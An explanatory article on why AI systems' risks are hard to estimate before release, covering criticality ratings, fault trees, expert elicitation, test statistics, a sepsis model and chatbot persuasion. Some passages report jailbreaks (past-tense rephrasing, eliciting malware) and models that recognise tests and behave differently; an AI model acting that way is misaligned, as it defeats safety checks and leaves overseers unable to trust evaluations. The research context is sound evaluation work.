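# Why the risks of an AI system are hard to assess before release

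## What a risk assessment of one AI system has to estimate

A risk assessment of an AI system estimates the system's risk before it goes into use. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and harm means damage to people, property, rights or institutions. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, may need the estimate to decide whether to release the system. A deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system in its own work, may need the estimate to decide whether to buy the system, and a regulator may need it to decide which rules should apply.

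Engineers routinely make such estimates for brakes and railway signals, but making them for AI systems is much harder. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in Karlsruhe, briefly explained why in *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021), a December interview on the website of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. He was then head of the German parliament's office for technology assessment, the study of a technology's possible consequences for society.

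According to Grunwald, assessors can work out possible risks for a given context of use, meaning who uses the system, on whom, and how, where and when. But actual use is often unpredictable, if only because market events and people's acceptance of a product are hard to foresee. People also find good and bad uses that nobody planned, so a system ends up being used outside its intended purpose, the use for which its provider supplies it. Grunwald concludes that safety depends on users' behaviour as well as the system's technical properties.

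For conventional software, experts have at least some reliable knowledge of how often errors occur and how they lead to danger. AI is often envisioned for future applications, for which nobody has such knowledge. As Grunwald told acatech, "data from the future does not exist". A machine-learning system that keeps learning in use can also pick up unwanted behaviour, so the assessor has to consider versions of the system that do not exist yet.

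The last two claims need qualifying. No forecaster has data from the future, and motor insurers manage quite well without it because they have long records of similar drivers on similar roads. The lack of such data matters more the newer the system and its use are. The contrast with conventional software is also too sharp, and acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), a press release from the month before, draws it even more sharply by saying that AI systems "change continuously" while in use. Some do, but many others, including most chatbots, keep the same model from one conversation to the next and change when the provider replaces it, much as ordinary software changes with an update.

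### Criticality

The interviewer had begun by asking whether an AI system with low criticality is harmless. Criticality measures an AI system's potential danger in a given context of use, and assessors set it before use begins. The European Commission had just proposed to regulate AI by levels of this kind. A month before the interview, *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, 2021), a white paper that Grunwald co-wrote, set out how such a rating might work. It has an English summary, *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*.

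Their rating has two dimensions. The first is the possibility and extent of harm to human life and other important legal interests, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The second is how much freedom people have to choose the system, configure it, avoid it or undo what it does. Criticality is higher when the possible harm is greater and people have less freedom to act. Other things equal, share-trading software that only recommends a sale is less critical than software that sells on its own. Criticality is also lower when people can undo the result, as they can with a wrong online order but not with a fatal accident. People have almost no way to avoid a system when one supplier has a monopoly or the state makes its use compulsory.

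Both dimensions depend on the context, so Heesen and colleagues want assessors to judge systems case by case. In the acatech press release, Heesen gives the example of software that detects hate speech. It seems fairly unobjectionable, but a totalitarian state could use it to find and remove criticism.

The white paper has difficulty estimating how likely the harm is. Safety engineers would normally use hazard analysis. A hazard is a property or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, and the analyst traces each one back to the component failures that could produce it. Werner Damm, another co-author, explains that this works for learning systems as long as the analysis is qualitative. It can show, for instance, that one faulty part would be enough to cause an accident. A quantitative analysis needs a probability for each failure, and Damm knew of no reliable method for finding the probability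 that a learning system misclassifies something.

The paper therefore uses uptake as a stand-in for the unknown probability of occurrence, assuming that the number of harms rises with the number of users and how often they use the system. It also considers how long a dangerous situation lasts and how well users can stop it, and notes that control weakens as systems pass wrong outputs to one another. Uptake is a sensible stand-in, but Grunwald says that market events and acceptance make it unpredictable, so before release the assessor still has to work with an unknown number.

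A second gap is that Heesen and colleagues expressly leave out illegal misuse and military applications, while Grunwald counts misuse among the surprises of real use. A system could therefore get a low rating and still be very useful to a criminal. This fits Grunwald's reply to the interviewer that low criticality means assessors initially assumed a low potential for harm and does not guarantee that it will stay low. Peter Dabrock, an ethicist who also worked on the white paper, warned that a risk classification could create a false sense of security.

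### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Grunwald's statement that empirical data are missing can mean several things, which economists have long had terms for. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group.

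Some risks of an AI system can be calculated. Suppose a skin clinic wants a system that sorts photographs of moles, and it has ten thousand earlier photographs from the same camera and the same kind of patient, each with a biopsy result. Staff can run the system on these photographs and calculate the share of cancers it misses. If nothing about the clinic changes, the share missed next year should be close to that figure.

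Assessors face uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, find it above all in general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, such as chatbots built on large language models. Once such a system can write code, anyone can foresee that somebody will get round its restrictions and have it write malware. They think it is unclear how to assign a probability to this before large-scale release. They may be slightly too pessimistic where earlier products exist. Knight observed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common feature, and the provider of a new chatbot can at least look at what happened with earlier ones.

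Ignorance goes deeper than uncertainty because some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010), a *Nature* article about scientific advice, gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, which seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. In the early stages, no formal assessment listed that harm as a possibility, and the warnings came from dissenters. Similarly, *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) points out that large language models show abilities in use that nobody foresaw during training. An assessor cannot rate the harm from an ability that no one knows the system has. Current examples of ignorance are hard to give because an assessor who can name a harm is uncertain about it rather than ignorant of it.

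An assessor has to decide what to do with a calculation when much of its input is uncertain. Stirling argues in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* that the techniques of risk assessment by definition do not apply under uncertainty and ignorance. The best evidence for this strict position is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a mature field with plenty of data. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of error or none, but Stirling reports that results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

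That is a good reason to distrust a single confident figure, but a weaker reason not to calculate at all. Stirling accepts risk methods for consumer products in normal use and for road and airline safety. Grunwald similarly concedes in the white paper that the usual methods can work for AI systems whose software properties and applications are already well known. Even a calculation with invented inputs has one modest use, which is to show what someone would have to know to estimate the risk.

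### The estimate as a sum

For one AI system, the calculation looks like this:

*expected harm per year = the sum, over all contexts of use, of (people × uses per person per year × probability of failure per use × probability that a failure causes harm × severity of the harm)*

This is the usual idea of risk as probability times magnitude, with the probability split into parts that different people would have to estimate. Disaster researchers similarly split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and Zanotti and colleagues apply that split to AI. Exposure is roughly the number of people and uses, and vulnerability is roughly the chance that a failure does damage. The split shows why an unremarkable product can carry a high risk. A system that recommends videos does little to any one viewer, but it reaches nearly everyone on the platform.

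"People" means those whom the system affects, who are not always the ones operating it. For example, a patient may bear the result of a question that a doctor typed. Severity can't simply be measured, because somebody has to decide how much a broken leg counts relative to an unfair refusal of a job before adding the two together. Heesen and colleagues found no widely shared way of weighing material against immaterial damage. If every harm counts as one, the sum gives the number of harms but doesn't measure how bad they are.

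Suppose the provider of a chatbot that advises people about their symptoms expects 100,000 users with ten consultations a year each, or a million in total. In tests the chatbot gave wrong advice 1% of the time, so the provider expects 10,000 pieces of wrong advice a year. Most users recover anyway or ask a doctor, so the provider assumes that 5% of these lead to harm, which gives an estimate of 500 harms a year. If the chatbot then becomes popular and its new users follow the advice more readily, this estimate will be too low.

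| | Estimate before release | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Consultations per user per year | 10 | 10 |
| Consultations with wrong advice | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong advice that causes harm | 5% | 10% |
| Harms per year | 500 | 50,000 |

The number of harms is a hundred times the estimate, even though the test result was right, because there are fifty times as many users as estimated and the chance of harm is twice as high. More testing would not have helped much. If another year of tests had shown that the true error rate was 0.9%, the estimate would only have dropped from 500 to 450.

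Total harm can also rise without any change in those five rows. Suppose another 50,000 people start using the chatbot to work out medicine doses for small children, four times a year each, and nobody tested this use. If 5% of the answers are wrong, and 30% of the wrong answers cause harm because small children have less margin for error, this adds 3,000 harms a year. That is six times the original estimate, from a group one-hundredth the size of the main one. The provider's estimate missed these harms because it had no term for this use.

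Each of Grunwald's obstacles affects part of the risk estimate. Market events, such as a rival closing or a phone maker installing the chatbot on every handset, mostly change the number of users. Acceptance changes both the number of users and how often they return. Less obviously, it affects reliance, which is how far users act on a system's output without checking it. If a user trusts the chatbot enough to stop calling the doctor, a wrong answer is more likely to do harm, even if the chatbot is no worse than before.

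Invented uses and misuse add new contexts, as the children's doses did, and the tested failure rate may not hold there. The calculation still works for misuse if "failure" covers any output that can lead to harm, including good malware that a chatbot writes on request. Learning and updates change the probability of failure itself, so the 1% may describe a version that people no longer use. Before release, every term has to be estimated from assumption or analogy, because there are no data from the future. The terms can also change together. In the example, the publicity that brought in five million users also brought in more trusting ones, which turned a fiftyfold error into a hundredfold one.

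### Harms that the sum cannot hold

The sum treats each use as a separate event and adds up the damage, which can underestimate the total harm. Heesen and colleagues note that the harm to a society can be larger than the individual harms put together, because effects amplify one another.

The symptom chatbot could cause harm without giving any wrong advice. During a bad flu week, it might tell every user with a certain cough to go to an emergency department. For each person the advice is cautious and defensible, and a tester would mark it correct. But if a few hundred thousand people follow it on the same evening, the combined demand creates queues that delay treatment for patients with heart attacks, some of whom have never used the chatbot.

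The harm an AI system causes can also depend on how many firms use it and how competitors respond. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's hiring software can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in her trade uses the same software, the same error can keep her out of the trade altogether, even though the failure rate per application is the same. A small trial would probably miss this because, as Zanotti and colleagues warn, some risks may appear only at the scale of a whole society. If a chatbot's success pushes a rival company to cut short its own testing, the rival's product causes the injuries, and an assessor who looks at one system at a time has no reason to count them.

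## From test results to the probability of harm

The provider can test the system before release, so the probability of failure looks like the easiest term in the sum to estimate. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have also spent decades estimating failures that are too rare to observe, but their methods only partly apply to AI systems.

### Hazard analysis and fault trees

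A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians might have a radar, a camera whose pictures go to a learning system that recognises people, and an actuator that presses the brake. The car should brake if either the radar or the camera system detects someone.

Hazard analysis can start as soon as the engineers know which subsystems the car will have. In a hazard and operability study, a review team applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each subsystem and each flow of information between subsystems. If the camera system makes "no" detection, the car could hit a pedestrian. If it makes "more" detections than there are people, the car could brake for a shadow and be hit from behind. The team works out which accidents each malfunction could cause and weights their severity by their likelihood.

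Once the design is settled, the engineers draw a fault tree. They start from the event they want to prevent, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian, and work backwards to the combinations of basic failures that would cause it. Here, either the actuator fails, or the radar and the camera system both miss the person. Even without numbers, the tree shows that the actuator is a single point of failure, so the designers should give it a backup. An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to the possible outcomes. Nuclear engineers combine the two methods, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Both were first used on a large scale in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

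The last step is to assign a probability to each basic failure. Suppose the actuator fails in one of ten million encounters with a pedestrian, and the radar and the camera system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they miss people independently, both miss the same person once in a million encounters, and the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of every million encounters.

In the white paper by Heesen and colleagues, Werner Damm objects to this last step. He thinks the guide-word study works very well for AI, because it does not matter how engineers built a function as long as they know the risk that its malfunction leads to an accident. The fault tree also works, until someone needs a failure probability for the learning system. In the example, the failure rate of one in 1,000 for the camera system was a guess. If the system actually misses one person in ten on snowy evenings, the car fails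 to brake about 100 times in a million on those evenings instead of 1.1.

Taken literally, Damm's objection is too strong. The skin clinic with ten thousand biopsied moles can measure how often its system misclassifies moles, at least for its own patients. Measurement is harder when failures have to be very rare. Aviation requirements, for example, allow a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can observe a rate that low in advance, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI model does not divide into parts in this way, and that fine-tuning or a new release can change how it decides. A fault tree therefore has to treat the whole model as one component, and engineers have no failure rates of parts from which to calculate the model's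 failure rate.

Damm may also have been too optimistic about the steps that don't use numbers. Those steps suit a pedestrian detector, which has one function, but a general-purpose AI system has no complete list of functions for a review team to go through. Classical methods assume that analysts can specify in advance how a system can fail, and Jackson and colleagues find that these methods fit large language models poorly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most capable AI systems, finds it unclear which hazardous events analysts should list for them.

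The guide words are also meant for finding malfunctions, and a chatbot that writes excellent malware on request is not malfunctioning. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a competence-based hazard, in contrast to hazards that come from a system's mistakes, and they expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms.

### Probabilities from expert judgement

Wisakanto and colleagues try to use the structure of the nuclear methods without relying on failure statistics. An assessor goes through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each item at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor then traces the steps from the system to the harm, and back from the harm to the system, before choosing a band for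 likelihood and another for severity, each spanning roughly a factor of ten, and writing down the reasons.

The bands avoid false precision, and the written reasons let a critic find the assumption she disagrees with. But somebody still has to choose the band. If one assessor expects a harm once in a hundred years and another expects it once in ten thousand, the framework makes their disagreement clear but doesn't provide the data to settle it.

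In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took a more ambitious approach and put numbers on every step. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. They first estimated these factors for attackers without AI, using past cases and security companies' data. Then they estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had a model that could solve certain tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

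The team put these questions to human experts for one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. Because this takes weeks or months, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were higher than the simulated experts', in places more than ten times as high.

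The simulated experts' estimates of the probability that a step of the attack succeeds were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed one. Still, the result suggests that a better failure probability would have removed only part of the disagreement. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because all the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

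Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is probably the best use for such numbers at present. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on judgement by pointing out that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates. Nuclear experts, however, judge plants with familiar parts and long operating records.

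Even with good estimates, a model can be wrong if it treats related factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, usually without justification. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. In the braking example, the radar and the camera system might both tend to miss small children half hidden by parked cars. If they always missed the same people, the car would fail to brake about once in 1,000 encounters, roughly 900 times the rate calculated from the fault tree. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for the probability of each attack step assuming the previous step succeeded.

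Damm's objection has therefore held up fairly well. Later researchers have filled the gap he described with organised judgement, but the measurements are mostly still missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

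### What a clean test proves

Testing depends less on judgement, but it covers only part of the calculation. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits the expected harm of each use into the same factors and links each one to a different kind of evidence. A test of a chatbot's answers is mainly evidence of how often the chatbot fails.

If a provider runs *n* independent tests, each with probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were higher, more than 95% of such test series would include at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* tests without a failure.

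| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

So a provider with 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that language models in use process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. An aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe for testing alone to support aviation's figure of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours.

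The bound is an upper limit, and the true number of failures may be zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares other ways to interpret the same clean result. Someone who relies only on observed frequencies might put the probability at zero. A Bayesian starts with an opinion about the failure rate and updates it using the test results. If she starts by treating every rate as equally likely, 10,000 clean tests leave her with an estimate of about one in 10,000, or 100,000 failures in a billion uses, but a different starting opinion would give a different answer. For harms such as a user's self-harm, the paper suggests using the upper bound as a deliberate, cautious overestimate of the risk.

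The paper also shows how much the probability of harm depends on what counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious injury once in a million conversations. If it has ten million conversations a year, it will almost certainly injure someone each year. A provider could truthfully describe this risk as one in a million or as a near certainty.

All these figures apply only if the tests are independent and the test inputs resemble real ones. Suppose the provider wrote 200 questions and had a computer rephrase each one 50 times. That makes 10,000 tests, but if the system treats all versions of a question alike, they provide only as much information as 200 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.5%, or 15 million failures in a billion uses.

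It is harder to check whether a test resembles real use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can vary by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the test, such as whether the model chooses between given answers or writes its own. With differences that large, an upper bound of 0.03% is of little use unless the test uses the same format as the product. *R-BED* accordingly ties every probability to one configuration of the system.

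### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

An ordinary test records only whether the system failed, so it doesn't distinguish a near failure from a safe answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the probability of the bad output the query's elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities of test queries, including those that came close to failing, to forecast how high the probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

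The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of perhaps 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query. Testers can run it many times and count the bad outputs, or, more cheaply, calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points should lie close to a straight line.
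4. Extend the line to rarer queries. For a million uses, read off the score of the worst query in a million and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that one of them, the Gumbel distribution, suits these scores.

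Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in 100 produces dangerous instructions once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries lowers the exponent by a third of its current value. The worst query in 10,000 then produces dangerous instructions about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries, run once each, would almost certainly have found no dangerous instructions.

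To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several versions of Claude, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error over all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

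Predicting to within a factor of ten is a good result for an event that testers have never seen. A tenfold error is also smaller than the hundredfold error in the symptom chatbot example, which came entirely from wrong assumptions about use. The method has been checked less thoroughly at the scale where providers would need it most. The experiments extrapolated to at most a few thousand times as many queries as in the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far.

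Their other, more troublesome assumption is that the test queries and the real queries come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of topics, wordings and intentions. This was true in the experiments because one language model wrote both sets. For an established product, last month's queries may be a good guide to next month's, but a new product has no earlier queries to learn from. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people may use it in new settings. The method can account for the number of uses only if someone already knows what those uses will be, and Grunwald's point was that nobody knows this before release.

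### The gap between tests and real use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. One of the three reasons they give is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right answers through shortcuts that would not help it answer a user's open question.

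Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that developers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. This direct comparison is strong evidence that benchmarks can miss such errors. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of over 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on medical benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. This is weaker evidence, since almost any system would give some bad answers in so many conversations.

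The remaining reason is that testers cannot think of everything. Researchers got past the safety training of some models simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers can easily add this trick to a test, but only after someone has found it.

Test findings are therefore only a lower bound on a system's worst behaviour. A red team, a group of testers who try to make a system misbehave, can prove that a chatbot is able to write working malware by getting it to do so. If the team fails, a cleverer prompt, another thousand attempts or access to more tools might still succeed. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that testers will usually miss some of what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, especially when the testers had little time or access.

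By contrast, a test can either overestimate or underestimate the average failure rate. A red team sends almost nothing but hostile requests, so the failure rate it measures may be far higher than the rate ordinary users would see. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that whole risk estimates can be too high or too low when they leave out the attackers' motives and the victims' defences. A provider therefore can't correct these errors by multiplying every test result by a large safety factor.

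Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, that models may behave differently when they notice, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. More tests of the same kind do not help, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass 10,000 tests as easily as 100. The upper bound of 3/*n* then applies only to its behaviour in tests.

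## How the setting and the people in it change the harm

Even if testers could measure a system's failure rate exactly, the harm it does would still depend on where it is used. The hate-speech detection software that Jessica Heesen described to acatech is an extreme example. On a social media platform, the harm comes mostly from mistakes, as when the software flags a harmless joke and the platform deletes it, so making the software more accurate reduces the harm. If a totalitarian state uses the same software against its critics, greater accuracy increases the harm, because the state correctly identifies more of them.

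The example slightly exaggerates how much the system stays the same. Hate speech and criticism of a government are different, so the state would probably have to retrain the software or define hate very broadly. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives a cleaner example, in which slightly inaccurate software scores students' writing. If teachers use the scores only as feedback on ungraded homework, an error does little damage. If a school uses them to grade assignments, an error may change a student's ranking for the year, and in a national exam it may keep her out of the university course she wanted.

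The national exam makes each error more severe without making errors more frequent. Other settings can make a system fail more often. Tan and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot is more likely to fail in a park than in an apartment because it has to cope with weather and uneven ground. The harm also depends on whether people can avoid the system. If a welfare office replaces its staff with a chatbot that understands only the standard language, people who speak a colloquial variety may lose access to help they can't get elsewhere.

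### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. The first is capability, or what the system and its technical parts do when evaluators test them in isolation. The second is human interaction, or how people use the system and how it affects them. The third is systemic impact, or the effect on larger systems such as the economy, public institutions or the natural environment.

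The harm from misinformation depends on the setting and the people in it. A capability test can measure how often a chatbot makes false statements, but evaluators have to study people using the chatbot to learn whether they believe those statements. That depends on who they are, why they are using it and whether the product clearly labels its output as synthetic. Any resulting decline in public trust in the media depends on further conditions, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

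In the symptom chatbot example, the 1% rate of wrong advice is a capability result. The share of wrong advice that leads to harm depends on human interaction, and the crowded emergency departments in a flu week are a systemic impact. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and a result in one layer can indicate a problem in another. For instance, if a system works badly for one group of users, that group may also do worse once the system is widely used.

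Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI systems that they knew of in October 2023. Most tested capability, and few covered the other two layers. The researchers think this is partly because of what developers choose to publish when they announce a large new system. The collection was incomplete and is now three years old, so it gives only a rough picture. Another reason for the imbalance is that a developer can run a capability test without any users, while systemic impacts may not appear until after release.

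### A sepsis warning in different hospitals

Some of the best evidence on how much the setting matters comes from American hospitals that checked the same sepsis prediction software on their own patients. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs and needs early treatment. Epic Systems, a patient-records software company, released the first version in 2018. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

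Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,500 stays in their own hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

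Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way can score well by predicting what clinicians already suspect, which is of little help to them. The Michigan team therefore left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic had used a definition of sepsis that mattered less to hospitals and patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

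Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It also said that the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms. The same scores can help one team and overburden another. But the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which takes all thresholds into account. A higher threshold would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis.

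Later checks found that the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

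A hospital's circumstances can also change quickly. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff and equipment.

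In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it first. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. They then found the threshold at which the model detects 60% of sepsis cases at each health system.

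| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Even after local tuning, scores at Michigan and Emory were not interchangeable. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before staff had a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of those with sepsis at Michigan.

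Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives, which depends on what staff do with the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe contrasts the model with TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A study at several hospitals found lower sepsis mortality with TREWS. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to the clinicians' involvement, but notes that the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they got from hospitals. The comparison therefore can't show how much their involvement contributed.

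### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

The developer's figures made the sepsis model look better than it was at Michigan. Tests can also make a system look more harmful than it is in ordinary use. A recent example is political persuasion by chatbots. In most experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. These experiments measure how persuasive the chatbot is in such a conversation, but not how often people would otherwise have one.

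Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

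The single open conversation moved opinion on a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no change. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

One reason is that the covert arguments seldom reached anyone. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily in talk about jobs and money, and had added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot when only a third of the group had seen a mention after five weeks.

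But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the covert arguments was about twice the group average, which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were probably weaker, since the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

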